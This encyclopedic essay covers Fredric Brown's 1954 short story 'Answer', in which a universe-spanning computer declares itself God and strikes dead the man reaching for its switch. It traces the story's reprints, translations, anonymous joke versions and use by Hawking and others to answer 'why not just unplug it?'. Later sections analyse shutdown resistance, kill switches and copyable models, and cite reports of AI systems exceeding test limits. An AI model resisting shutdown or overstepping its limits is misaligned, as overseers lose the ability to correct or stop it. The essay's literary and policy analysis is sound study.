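# Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954): the computer that declares itself God

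## The story, its author and its publication

The American writer Fredric Brown published "Answer", a science fiction story of about 250 words, in 1954. In the story, a switch joins the computers of every inhabited planet in the universe into one machine. A man asks the machine whether there is a God, and it replies that there is one now. When a second man jumps for the switch, lightning strikes him down. The exchange later circulated as an unattributed joke, and writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have used it to explain why a very capable machine might be hard to turn off.

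### Fredric Brown

Brown (1906–1972) grew up in Cincinnati, worked in offices and then as a proofreader in Milwaukee, and wrote mostly crime fiction. His first novel, *The Fabulous Clipjoint* (1947), won an Edgar, the best-known American prize for mystery writing, and its success let him write full-time. The mystery scholar Curtis Evans, in CrimeReads' *Fredric Brown: Chronicler of Con Artists, Clowns, and Capitalist Excess* (2024), counts twenty-one further crime novels, five science fiction novels and more than 260 short pieces between 1940 and 1965. One of the longer science fiction stories, "Arena", became a *Star Trek* episode in 1967.

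Within science fiction, Brown's speciality was the short-short, or vignette, a complete story of one to three pages that usually ends in a surprise. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Brown, Fredric*, thirty-eight of the forty-seven pieces in his 1961 collection *Nightmares and Geezenstacks* are vignettes, with "sudden joke climaxes whose ironies are often cruel". The novelist David Drake, in a preface to a later reprint of Brown's *Answer*, called him the master of the form. Drake thought it remarkably difficult to tell a real story in 300 to 500 words. Arthur C. Clarke had managed it, but Drake could think of nobody who had done it more often, or more consistently well, than Brown. "Answer" is even shorter than that, and Drake said that it looks easy to copy but that his own attempts had failed every time.

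Brown was an atheist and said so in his memoir "It's Only Everything". The magazine *Goliard* published it in April 1965, according to the index kept by the science fiction trade magazine Locus. A visit from a young Jehovah's Witness had prompted Brown's recollections. As a boy he attended a Presbyterian church, although he described his father as an atheist and his mother as a mild agnostic. When he learned that his mother was dying of cancer, he promised God that he would become a missionary if she lived. She died, and Brown decided that Christianity, apart from some of its ethics, was "a mess of crap". He remembered feeling relieved when he admitted his atheism.

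Evans checked this account and found the dates wrong. Brown put his mother's death in 1920, when he was about fourteen, but she died on December 2, 1923, when he was seventeen. The relative who died in 1920 was his grandmother. Jack Seabrook's *Martians and Misplaced Clues* (1993), the best-known book on Brown, repeats the 1920 date because Seabrook relied on Brown's recollections. The memoir is therefore rather poor evidence of when Brown formed the beliefs he held in 1965, though it is good evidence of the beliefs themselves.

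"Answer" may well be an atheist's joke, in which the only God is one that somebody has wired together. But that reading is an inference, since Brown published the memoir eleven years after the story, and Evans's CrimeReads essay, which is mostly about the crime novels, never mentions "Answer".

### What happens in the story

Brown opens with a ceremony in which Dwar Ev solders the last connection of a circuit with gold, while a dozen television cameras send pictures of the work across the universe. He nods to Dwar Reyn and goes to stand by a switch. Brown then explains the switch's purpose in one sentence of just under fifty words, about a fifth of the story. It will connect the "monster computing machines" of all ninety-six billion populated planets at once into a single "supercalculator" that combines the knowledge of all the galaxies. Brown also calls this a "cybernetics machine". Cybernetics,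 the study of control and communication in machines and animals, was a new field in the early 1950s, and Brown uses the word simply to mean a computer.

Dwar Reyn says a few words to an audience of trillions, pauses, and gives the signal. Dwar Ev throws the switch. The joined machine hums with the power of ninety-six billion planets, and lights flash and settle along its miles-long panel. Dwar Ev steps back and offers Dwar Reyn the honour of asking the first question. Dwar Reyn says he will ask one that "no single cybernetics machine" has been able to answer, which implies that people have already tried it on the separate computers without success. He turns to the machine and asks whether there is a God.

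The reply comes at once, without the click of a relay, an electrically operated switch used in some early computers. The speed and silence suggest that the machine did not have to work anything out. "Yes, now there is a God," it says. Dwar Ev is suddenly afraid and leaps for the switch. The story ends thirty-one words after the reply, when lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

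Although the story is very short, retellings often get it wrong, most often about the size of the joined machine. Many summaries have it spanning a galaxy, and TV Tropes' *Fredric Brown*, a page on a fan-written site about storytelling conventions, reduces it to "all the computers in the world". Brown wrote "universe" and "all the galaxies". The difference matters a little to the plot, because Brown's scale leaves no outside civilisation, with a computer of its own, to come and help.

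Readers also merge the two men, Dwar Ev and Dwar Reyn. Reviewing a collection of Brown's stories, Kirkus Reviews (2001) called this one "The Answer" and summarized it as a tale in which an inventor asks about God's existence and both he and his machine "pay the ultimate price" for it. In the story, Dwar Reyn asks the question and is apparently unharmed. Lightning strikes Dwar Ev when he goes for the switch, and the machine survives. The Kirkus summary makes the story about punishment for impiety, an old theme, but Brown lets people ask the machine whatever they like, and the trouble starts when one of them tries to turn it off.

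Most retellings fill in details that Brown leaves unstated. He writes that the bolt "struck him down", so it is fair to assume, but not certain, that Dwar Ev died. Brown also doesn't say that the machine sent the lightning, though the clear sky and the timing make any other explanation hard to believe.

The lightning at the end of the story locks the machine on, because a shut, or closed, electrical switch lets current through. The wording can mislead, since "shut" sounds like "shut off". The same switch started the machine and is the only means Brown mentions of stopping it. It connects the planets' computers rather than controlling their power, so opening it would have split the machine back into its parts, presumably leaving each planet's computers running as before. Brown doesn't say whether someone on another planet could have cut the link from that end, and a story this short has no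 room for the question.

### First publication and reprints

"Answer" seems to have first appeared in *Angels and Spaceships*, a collection of Brown's stories that E. P. Dutton of New York published in hardcover in 1954 at $2.75. The bibliographic website Author Wars' *Answer* page starts its list of printings with the collection, and the awards and anthology database sfadb's *Isaac Asimov* page credits the story to the same book and to no magazine. Many of Brown's other vignettes began in magazines. Locus lists several that appeared in *Galaxy* or *Ellery Queen's Mystery Magazine* around the same time, and Kirkus Reviews reports the novelist Barry Malzberg's observation that pulp editors used such pieces as filler.

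The publication year, 1954, is secure. It appears in the bibliographies, on the copyright page of the first edition, and in Texas A&M University Libraries' *Angels and spaceships* record for a book-club copy. The month is a little less certain. Telltale Books' bookseller listing, *Answer*, gives September, but Author Wars' *Angels and Spaceships* entry takes the month from William Contento, who compiled an index of science fiction collections, and every later mention of September may go back to him. The headline of Bustle's popular retelling, *This One Page Fredric Brown Story From 1950*, gives a date four years too early.

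Victor Gollancz published a British edition of *Angels and Spaceships* in 1955. In the United States, Bantam reissued the collection as a twenty-five-cent paperback titled *Star Shine*, so some older readers remember the story from a book by that name. The well-known science fiction critics Groff Conklin and Damon Knight both reviewed the hardcover. Author Wars lists Conklin's review in *Galaxy* for March 1955 and Knight's in *Science Fiction Quarterly* for that May.

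After that the story appeared mainly in anthologies, and the editors did not all choose it for the same reason. Edmund Crispin, an English crime novelist who also edited science fiction, included it in *Best SF 3* in 1958 and again in *The Stars and Under* ten years later. Brian Aldiss put it in *Space Opera* (1974), and that title suggests the story's ninety-six billion planets appealed to him at least as much as its computer. Robert Bloch, who wrote *Psycho*, included it in *The Best of Fredric Brown* in 1977.

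Knight, on the other hand, was interested in the story's computer. He reprinted "Answer" in *The Metal Smile* (1968), a sixty-cent paperback. Schlock Value's *"Answer" by Fredric Brown* (2017), a reader's review, reproduces the cover copy. It opens with the warning once printed on punched cards, against folding, bending or mutilating them, and then suggests that thinking machines might prove better at surviving than their makers, which is a fair description of Brown's last sentence. Isaac Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg, usually with a third editor, included "Answer" in at least six books during the 1980s, three of them collections about computers or robots. The blurb for one of these, reproduced on Asimov Reviews' *Those Amazing Electronic Thinking Machines* page, says that science fiction writers had captured people's fears about computers, "justified and unjustified", and that the arrival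 of microcomputers in homes, schools and offices had revived those fears.

Two anthologies from 1977 differ from these because they came more from computing than from science fiction. Dennie Van Tassel's *Computers, Computers, Computers* mixes stories with verse and newspaper humour. The table of contents on books.stoecker.eu's *Computers, computers, computers!* page lists Van Tassel's introduction, "Make Way for the Machines", on page 9 and "Answer" on page 13, ahead of everything else in the book, including a chapter by Robert Heinlein. Van Tassel placed a limerick about robots or computers before each story. According to Author Wars' *Computers, Computers, Computers* entry, the limericks had first appeared in *Datamation*, a trade magazine for people who ran computers for a living. "Answer" seems to serve as the book's opening joke, and it would have suited that role because it is two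 pages long, needs no technical knowledge, and could amuse anyone who had worked beside a large computer.

Abbe Mowshowitz's *Inside Information* was a more serious book. Addison-Wesley published it in its computer science series, and Open Library's *Inside information* record shows an index and thirty-four pages of bibliography, which is a lot for a book of stories. Mowshowitz studied how computers affect society, and an IEEE newsletter's *Book review* (1976) had called an earlier work of his on that subject "profound and learned". He grouped his selections by theme, with an essay for each part. One part is titled *The New Dispensation*, a religious phrase for a new divine order, and another is titled *Information and Power*. "Answer" could illustrate either theme. Mowshowitz probably chose it to give students something to argue about, which would make *Inside Information* an early use of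 the story to teach about real computers.

More recent reprints have kept "Answer" easy to find. NESFA Press, the publishing arm of a Boston science fiction club, collected all of Brown's short science fiction in *From These Ashes* (2001). Baen Books included "Answer" in *The World Turned Upside Down*, the anthology for which Drake wrote his preface. Jim Baen's afterword there compares the story with one of Asimov's. Penguin reprinted it in *A Science Fiction Omnibus* in 2007, and audio and ebook versions have appeared since.

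Critics tend to treat "Answer" as the best known of the vignettes but discuss it only briefly. Kirkus Reviews called it the most famous of them but got its ending wrong, and found the collection "gimmicky" but worth reading. In an article on computers in fiction, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites it as an example of machines that evolve until they are literally godlike. The survey in Atari Archives' *The computer in science fiction* guesses that Brown's story was probably the first to take this view of computers.

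### Translations

"Answer" has been widely translated, as one would expect of a 250-word story with a punchline. Author Wars lists a Dutch version in 1957 and versions in at least nine other languages by 1992, including French, Polish, Portuguese and Hungarian. Most translators kept the plain title. The French version, which Author Wars lists as *La réponse*, appeared in 1974 in a paperback called *Histoires de machines*, so French editors also classed it as a machine story. A German version of 1984 is titled "Du sollst dir kein Bild machen", the words of the biblical commandment against making graven images. This title makes the joined machine an idol and its builders idolaters, a judgment Brown did not make.

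On September 27, 2026, the Milan newspaper *il Giornale* printed the story in Italian under the headline *Quando l'uomo chiese al super elaboratore* ("When man asked the supercomputer"). The editors credited the translation to ChatGPT and described the story as unpublished in Italy. They were wrong to call it unpublished, and only the ChatGPT translation can have been new. Author Wars' *La risposta* entry dates an Italian version to 1961 and lists four Italian books that contain the story, from publishers including Einaudi and Mondadori.

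The Italian translation reads smoothly and gets the plot right, but it blurs some details that readers already tend to miss. Brown's "trillions" of viewers become a thousand billion, or about ten for each planet, though Brown's own figure is also low for so many planets. The question that "no single cybernetics machine" could answer becomes one that no cybernetics machine has ever answered, and omitting "single" removes the reason for joining the computers. The lightning throws Dwar Ev to the ground, which makes his death seem less likely than Brown's phrase does. Brown's lightning fuses the switch shut, but in the Italian the switch is melted and jammed for ever, so an Italian reader has to work out from the rest of the story that it jammed in the "on" position.

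## The question and the reply, and how they became an anonymous joke

### How the reply works

Believers and atheists disagree about whether there is a God, but both usually assume that the answer never changes and that nothing anyone builds could change it. The "Yes" that opens the machine's reply fits this assumption, but the word "now" contradicts it. "Now" implies that God came into being when Dwar Ev threw the switch, and the only new thing in the universe at that moment is the machine.

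The machine implies that it is God without saying so. Strictly speaking, "now there is a God" doesn't rule out an earlier one. But people rarely add "now" to something that has always been true, so readers infer that there was no God before and that the machine has become one. The fear on Dwar Ev's face shows that he infers the same.

The reply is also accurate, since Dwar Reyn asks the question after the computers are joined. A minute earlier the right answer would presumably have been no, yet the separate computers had failed to answer. Perhaps none of them had enough information to rule God out. Brown doesn't explain their failure, and the punchline works anyway.

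Readers have understood the reply in different ways. Arthur C. Clarke took it as close to a true report. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), he suggested that theologians had made an understandable mistake, and that the human task may be to create God, not to worship him. *The machines are taking over*, a post on the blog Rough Type, discusses a joke version from 1961 and treats the line as a boast, a case of people giving their computers "delusions of grandeur". Kyle Silfer reads it as a claim to rule, and wrote in *Deus Est Machina* that the project ends badly, or maybe well, "depending on your attitude toward machine rule".

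Whether the reply is true depends on what "God" means. Christians traditionally hold that God made the world, knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good. The joined machine has the combined knowledge of all the galaxies, which is immense but no more than the separate computers already held. Its power is more impressive, assuming it sent the lightning, because Brown mentions nothing in the circuit that could produce a bolt from a clear sky. But it did not make the world, since people built it in a universe that already existed. It also does poorly on goodness, because the only thing it does besides talk is strike down a man who tried to turn it off. It might count as a god like Zeus, who also threw thunderbolts and was not especially good, but it is not the God that Dwar Reyn was presumably asking about.

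The lightning also counts against reading the reply as a mere boast, since the machine backs up its words almost at once. The reply is best read as a claim to rule. Such a claim holds if the claimant can enforce it, and Brown's machine enforces its own against the one person who challenges it. But the machine gives no orders, and the story ends before anyone learns what it wants.

### Asimov's "The Last Question"

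Two years later, Isaac Asimov also ended a story with a computer in the role of God. "The Last Question" appeared in *Science Fiction Quarterly* in November 1956. It begins in 2061 with a five-dollar bet over drinks between two attendants of a giant computer called Multivac. They ask Multivac whether anyone can reverse the increase in entropy that will eventually put out every star. Multivac replies that it has too little data for a meaningful answer. Over the next ten trillion years, people ask ever more advanced computers the same question and always get the same reply. After the stars have died and the last human mind has merged with the computer, the computer keeps working alone until it finds the answer. Nobody is left to hear it, so the computer demonstrates it by saying "Let there be light!"

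Jim Baen, whose afterword accompanies "Answer" in the Baen Books reprint of Brown, read Asimov's story first. When he read "Answer" some years later, he immediately thought it was the same story. He then decided that it "wasn't anything like the same story" and just happened to have the same plot. Because of this, as a publisher, he stopped worrying much about originality and cared more about how well a writer told the story. He said he had built three lines of science fiction books on that principle.

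Baen was right about the bare outline of the plot. In both Brown's story and Asimov's *The Last Question*, people build an enormous computer, ask it the biggest question they can think of, and end up with a God. Brown's computer has a miles-long panel, and Asimov's Multivac has a "cold, clicking, flashing face" that also goes on for miles. But Asimov's computer creates, which Brown's never does. It also doesn't call itself God, and Asimov leaves readers to recognize the opening of Genesis. It has no opponent and nobody left to rule, so readers have little reason to suspect it of boasting or seizing power, and the ending is consoling rather than threatening like Brown's.

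Schlock Value prefers Brown's version, partly because it takes one page where Asimov's takes seven or eight. The same review retells an anecdote from *Isaac Asimov's Treasury of Humor*, in which people kept telling Asimov a joke about a computer and God, and he would howl that he had written that story. If the anecdote is accurate, Asimov took the joke for a worn-down version of his own story, though its punchline is much closer to Brown's.

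### The joke versions

The earliest known dated printing of the joke is in *Life* magazine, in the spring of 1961. Rough Type quotes the passage, which comes from a long feature by Warren R. Young on computers taking over human work. Young writes that computer designers had come to treat the story as only a "macabre joke". A programmer, fed up after devoting his whole career to a computer that is never wrong, asks it whether there is a God. The computer whirs, flickers and buzzes, and at last clicks out "THERE IS NOW".

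Other tellers attached the joke to particular machines and people. Alwyn Scott told it in a 2000 book review for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, quoted on the web page *Inventing Gods*. He set it in the days of ENIAC, the thirty-ton American computer unveiled in 1946, and had a group of engineers ask the question. In *The Funnies*, John Van Gardner, who serviced IBM machines at the aircraft maker Lockheed, set his version in the early 1960s, when manufacturers kept announcing faster computers. In it, the world's greatest scientists build a machine with infinite memory that takes no time to read, and then have to find a problem worthy of it.

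A third version names UNIVAC, the first American commercial computer. Open Yesterday's Pages' *UNIVAC's birthday* (2025) tells it as an old joke in which the machine spits out a little card. The card is a slightly odd detail because, as the same post explains, UNIVAC read magnetic tape and needed a special converter to take data from cards. Somebody probably added the famous name to an existing joke.

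The best-known teller may be Joseph Campbell, the scholar of mythology. In an episode of the public television series *Joseph Campbell and the Power of Myth* that aired on May 30, 1988, Campbell mentioned that he had just bought a computer and was struggling with it. The interviewer, Bill Moyers, prompted him to tell a "wonderful story" that Moyers thought was about President Eisenhower. In Campbell's telling, Eisenhower goes into a room full of computers and asks whether there is a God. After about ten minutes of flashing lights and turning wheels, a voice says, "Now there is." Campbell added that, as something of an authority on gods, he had identified the one in his own IBM machine as an Old Testament god, with "a lot of rules, and no mercy". Neither man mentioned Brown or offered any evidence that Eisenhower had done such a thing.

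The finance writer Andrew Tobias posted a longer version, *Does God Exist?*, online on November 12, 1996. Scientists at Princeton ask the university's largest computer whether God exists and get an error message, "not enough processing power". They get the same message after linking nearly all the world's supercomputers for an hour, and again after adding tens of millions of personal computers through the internet. Finally they connect every chip in every appliance, carburettor and digital watch, and get the answer, "There is now." Of these jokes, only Tobias's keeps Brown's idea of joining computers together to make the God. The repeated failures resemble Asimov's story more than Brown's, so the two stories may have merged in the retelling.

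| Version | Machine | Who asks | Delay | Reply | Does anyone reach for a switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 1954 | Computers of ninety-six billion planets | Dwar Reyn | None | "Yes, now there is a God." | Yes, Dwar Ev |
| *Life*, 1961, in Rough Type | A computer that is always right | A weary programmer | Unstated, but "at last" | "THERE IS NOW" | No |
| Campbell, 1988, in *Joseph Campbell and the Power of Myth* | A room full of computers | Eisenhower | About ten minutes | "Now there is." | No |
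| Tobias, 1996 | Every chip in the world | Princeton scientists | Over an hour, with three failures | "There is now." | No |
| Scott, 2000, in *Inventing Gods* | The most powerful computer ever conceived | Engineers | "Several tense minutes" | "There is now." | No |
| Van Gardner, undated | A machine with infinite memory | The Chief Scientist | A few seconds | "There is now." | No |
| Open Yesterday's Pages, 2025 | UNIVAC | Scientists | Several minutes | "THERE IS NOW." | No |

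Brown's machine answers without the click of a relay, and the silence is part of what makes it frightening. People who retold the story as a joke added clicking. This suits a joke told aloud, because the wait builds suspense and the teller can act out the lights and noises. It also matches what the public knew of computers. John Kobler's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (The Saturday Evening Post, 1950) described an IBM machine whose glass panels blinked furiously "with a click-clacking sound".

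The reply changed too. "There is now" drops the "Yes" and puts the surprising word last, as a comedian would. This wording has become so familiar that even Schlock Value's review of Brown's story gives the last line as "There is now!"

Almost every retelling leaves out the switch and the lightning, though Stephen Hawking's version keeps the lightning, according to the blog post *There is now…*. Tellers probably cut what follows the punchline because that is where a joke normally stops. But without the switch, nobody in the joke tries to stop the machine, so the story becomes one about people who were too proud of a computer rather than about losing control of it.

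### How Brown lost the credit and got it back

Young attributed the story to computer designers in general and named no author. A year later Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, surveyed computers in science fiction for a trade magazine. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962) covers about thirty stories and doesn't discuss Brown's. It lists an "Answer", but as a story about using computers to study mental processes, which is evidently a different one. Ascher said the survey was incomplete, so the omission proves little. Still, if she had known Brown's story, it would have been an obvious choice for readers who worked with computers.

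By 1968 the missing credit annoyed Clarke. In Playboy he called "Answer" the most famous short science fiction story of the age, and said it was high time that Brown got credit from the journalists who "endlessly rediscover and quote him". In Clarke's own retelling, the machine makes sure that people no longer control its power supply before it replies, "Now there is", whereas in Brown's story the reply comes first.

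Science fiction fans had never forgotten who wrote the story. In November 1986 the critic David Langford reviewed Raymond Leonard's novel *Omega*, about a supercomputer built to solve humanity's problems, for the games magazine *White Dwarf*. Langford complained that the book took endless pages to reach the "timeworn punchline" of Brown's one-page story, which "every fan knows". Less than two years later, Moyers and Campbell were on television telling an anonymous story about Eisenhower with the same punchline.

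The two audiences met on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. In July 2002 the Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick came across a review that called the exchange "an ancient joke from the days of computer punch cards". He replied with a link to the text, saying it was a famous short-short by Brown that had appeared in at least seventeen anthologies, not an ancient joke. He added that the story might well be older than the routine use of punched cards. When another subscriber, Chuck Kuecker, pointed out that the US census had used such cards in 1890, Broderick answered that he had meant cards in computers, and admitted that he didn't know exactly when in the 1950s those came in. They came in earlier, since The Saturday Evening Post described operators feeding punched cards into ENIAC more than four years before Brown's book.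 Broderick was right about the author, but the mention of punch cards isn't enough to tell whether the joke or the story is older.

His correction did not spread far. Well over a decade later, *Divine in(ter)vention*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, announced that it had solved a "computing myth" by tracing the tale to Brown. It suggested that Brown's mistake was to write a story so short that people could tell it as a joke. This is plausible, since someone can tell the whole of "Answer" in under a minute, and hardly anyone names the author of a joke.

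### Was Brown first?

Reference works often say, on thin evidence, that Brown was the first to use the punchline. One page cited for this is the Schlock Value review, but the reviewer had "no idea what the first one was" and supposed that dozens of people had told the story. The review says only that Brown was two years ahead of Asimov. Bibliographies can show when Brown's story appeared, but not whether anyone had told the joke before.

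Scott's account is the main evidence against Brown. If engineers told the joke when ENIAC was new, it is several years older than the story. But Scott was writing about half a century later, and people often misdate jokes. Clarke, who knew Brown's story well enough to defend its author, wrote in 1968 that the story was almost twenty years old, when it was fourteen. Van Gardner's version is set in the early 1960s, which is not necessarily when he heard it. Similarly, the UNIVAC version could have started at any time after the machine became famous.

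Writers had compared a computer to an oracle and linked one with God before 1954. In January 1950, Time's *The Thinking Machine* described a Harvard computer as a sibyl, or prophetess, whose followers brought her their problems as the ancient Greeks had taken theirs to the oracle at Delphi. It is a short step from that comparison to asking the computer about God. In Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953), monks use a computer to list all of God's names, and the stars go out when the list is complete. Neither the article nor Clarke's story contains Brown's question or reply.

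Comparing the story with the jokes doesn't settle which came first either. People tend to cut stories when they retell them, which would explain why the jokes lack Brown's lightning. But a writer who heard a good joke might have added the lightning to give it a proper ending. Brown could even have been mocking an existing joke full of clicking when he wrote that no relay clicked, although anyone who had read a magazine article about computers would have expected the noise.

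No one has found a printed version of the joke from before September 1954, so "Answer" is the earliest known appearance of the punchline, and Brown is its most likely inventor. An earlier cartoon or newspaper column could still show that someone else used it first.

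## The story as an answer to "why not just unplug it?"

### Stephen Hawking's two versions

In June 2014 the comedian John Oliver interviewed the physicist Stephen Hawking for the satirical news programme *Last Week Tonight*, which released the conversation as *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*. Hawking had recently written that creating artificial intelligence would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Oliver asked what a robot could do that he couldn't fight off by just unplugging it. Hawking replied with a story in which scientists built an intelligent computer and first asked it whether there is a God. It answered, "There is now," and lightning struck the plug "so it couldn't be turned off". Oliver said this was the most terrifying story he had ever heard, and Hawking agreed.

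Hawking introduced it only as "a story" and didn't name Brown. Flavorwire's account of the interview, *The Computer Believes It's God*, didn't name him either, and its headline makes the computer sound deluded.

The story appears again in Hawking's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), published seven months after his death. Chapter nine, on whether artificial intelligence will outsmart people, ends with a separate question about why anyone worries when humans can surely always "pull the plug". Hawking answers only that people asked a computer whether there is a God, and the computer said, "There is now," and fused the plug. He again doesn't name Brown. Shortform's *Top Quotes From Brief Answers to the Big Questions* includes the exchange, so some readers now know the punchline as Hawking's.

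Earlier in the same chapter, Hawking mentions a report to the European Parliament recommending a kill switch in every robot. He remarks that this didn't help the scientists travelling with Hal, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but that was fiction". A few pages later, his own answer to "why not just unplug it?" also comes from fiction. The film is an odd example, because its surviving astronaut does shut Hal down, although only after Hal has killed the rest of the crew.

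In Brown's story, the lightning comes after Dwar Ev goes for the switch. Both of Hawking's versions leave him out, and the computer protects itself before anyone tries to turn it off, as it does in Arthur C. Clarke's 1968 retelling. This is a better reply to Oliver, who imagined a fight in which he would at least reach the plug. In the 2018 version, the computer also explicitly fuses the plug, whereas Brown never explains the lightning. The wording is a little unlucky, because in British English a plug that has "fused" has usually blown its fuse, which cuts the power.

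### Other writers on artificial intelligence

Some writers on AI have credited Brown. Calum Chace, who writes about AI and society, posted the full story on his website in 2013, with the author's name and the date. Two years later the neuroscientist Christof Koch opened his Scientific American book review, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, by retelling the first part of the story and quoting the rest. He was reviewing *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considers machines far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Koch thought Brown's foreboding matched the worries of scientists and policy makers at the time, and described Bostrom as looking for safeguards against the kind of ending "Answer" has.

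Koch argued that the danger depends on a machine's ultimate goals, not on how smart it is. In one of his examples, a fairly narrow program told to maximize investment returns at all costs might start a war because it had invested in industries that would profit from it. Such a program would not seem godlike, as Brown's computer does, but it might do its damage before anyone thought of turning it off.

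In *Robots, Imagination, And Spirit*, a column on robots and religion, Phillips (2019) also names Brown but gives the reply in the joke's wording and ends the retelling there. Phillips treats the story as being about a robot that becomes omniscient and doesn't mention the switch.

Oliver's question now appears more often than Brown's story. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), an article on international law, uses "Why can't we just unplug it?" as a section heading. In September 2026, several news outlets ran articles on AI "kill switches", and *il Giornale* printed its Italian translation of "Answer" the same month. The news may have prompted the editors to print it, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

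### Turing and Wiener

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed switching off intelligent machines on BBC radio on May 15, 1951, three years before Brown's "Answer". He said that people would still feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". His point was about human pride, and he left open whether the method would work.

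In another talk that year, Turing came nearer to Brown's plot. He expected thinking machines to sharpen their wits by talking to one another and eventually to take control, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The general fear was about eighty years old when Brown wrote, and Turing had already connected it with computers. But he did not describe a machine that stops someone from switching it off.

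The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* gave Brown's "cybernetics machine" its name, took up the question in a lecture in December 1959. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. Machines work so quickly, he argued, that their makers may understand what one is doing only long after it has finished. Similarly, good brakes don't help a driver who sees the wall too late. Wiener also compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. In the same way, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

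Wiener's machine can cause harm without resisting shutdown or being fast or clever. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible. Although people could stop the factory at any time, the owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Dwar Ev has the information that Wiener's factory owner lacks, because the machine tells him what it is and he believes it at once. He is standing a step or so from the switch, yet he still fails to turn the machine off. Brown adds to Turing and Wiener a machine that defends its switch. This is more frightening than Wiener's heap of bottles and much easier to remember, which is probably why Hawking told Oliver Brown's story rather than Wiener's. But Wiener's argument is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on a machine that can strike people with lightning.

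### The story as an argument

Hawking offered the story as a reply, so it is fair to ask what argument it contains. It seems to need five steps:

1. The joined machine becomes vastly more powerful than its makers at one stroke.
2. It understands that Dwar Ev is a threat to it.
3. It prefers to keep running.
4. It can act faster than he can.
5. There is no other switch.

If all five hold, people cannot turn the machine off.

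Brown's text clearly shows the fourth step, since the lightning strikes while Dwar Ev is still trying to grab the switch. It also shows part of the first step. The computers join "all at once", and a second or two later the machine has a power that nobody expected, but Brown doesn't say where that power comes from.

The reader has to infer the remaining steps. The timing of the lightning suggests that the machine understood what Dwar Ev was about to do, but an automatic device that struck anyone who came near the switch would have looked the same. Brown gives the machine no motive, so support for the third step has to come from outside the story. The fifth step relies on Brown not mentioning any other switch.

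The first step matters most because the machine couldn't have stopped Dwar Ev from opening the circuit without the lightning. A machine that could throw lightning anywhere could also protect a hundred switches as easily as one. The story therefore depends on the one event that Brown doesn't explain. That is fine in a short-short, but anyone who uses the story to answer Oliver needs to replace the lightning with something a real machine could do.

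### Does power arrive all at once?

People who think the story misleading can start with that first step. Real AI systems arrive in stages, each somewhat more capable than the last, and their developers can slow down between stages. OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had dangerous cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the start of September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned a broad release soon, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first. In the story, Dwar Reyn's first question goes out live to trillions of people, and nobody seems to have tested the joined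 machine beforehand.

The stages can be uneven, and nobody can be sure that the next one will be small. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in August that it had an unreleased "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one between two of the company's models earlier that year.

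Druzin and colleagues defend something close to Brown's first step. They describe an "intelligence explosion", in which a system improves its own abilities, gets better at improving them, and very quickly passes human intelligence. Slower dangers, such as climate change, allow some trial and error, but they warn that people might get only one chance with this one. They present this as a risk of unknown probability, whereas the staged releases have happened. The record so far favours the objection, although past gradual steps don't rule out a sudden one.

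### Does testing catch the danger in time?

Brown's ceremony also lacks testing before release, and the evidence on testing is less comforting. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24, 2026), Mills reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could ever be safe to release. More than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates spoke to Mills. They said some of these models had been hard to contain or control even during tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models inside the companies, sell narrower products based on them, or stop training stronger ones.

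This supports both sides of the argument. Staff are debating the danger before the models are released, which is the purpose of testing. But a model has to be running before anyone can test it. Brown's machine goes from untried to all-powerful when someone throws a single switch, while a modern system may be in use inside a company for months without being released.

Testers can also miss things. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that AI systems at several companies had gone beyond the limits set for them in tests, and that researchers discovered some of this only later. The researchers could presumably have stopped the systems at any time, but for a while they didn't know they had a reason to, a difficulty Wiener would have recognized. Koch made a similar point in the *Superintelligence* review, writing that the age of machines might arrive with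 no warning, unlike the first breaking of the sound barrier, which came with a sonic boom. Brown's machine, by contrast, reveals the danger by declaring itself God.

### Is there only one switch?

The last objection is that people can stop a real system at many points. Its operators can halt the program, block its internet access or shut down the computers it runs on, and the law increasingly requires them to have such controls. Druzin and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires a way to deactivate some systems safely, although they doubt how well it would work in practice. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them".

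This objection is weaker for an AI that can be copied. Opening the one switch in Brown's story would have disconnected the whole machine. A present-day AI model is a file that many computers can run at the same time. Each copy is complete, so stopping one doesn't stop the others. A developer can shut down every copy on its own computers, but if it has published the file for anyone to download, nobody can be sure of finding them all. Without the lightning that protects its switch, Brown's machine would in that respect be easier to turn off than a real one.

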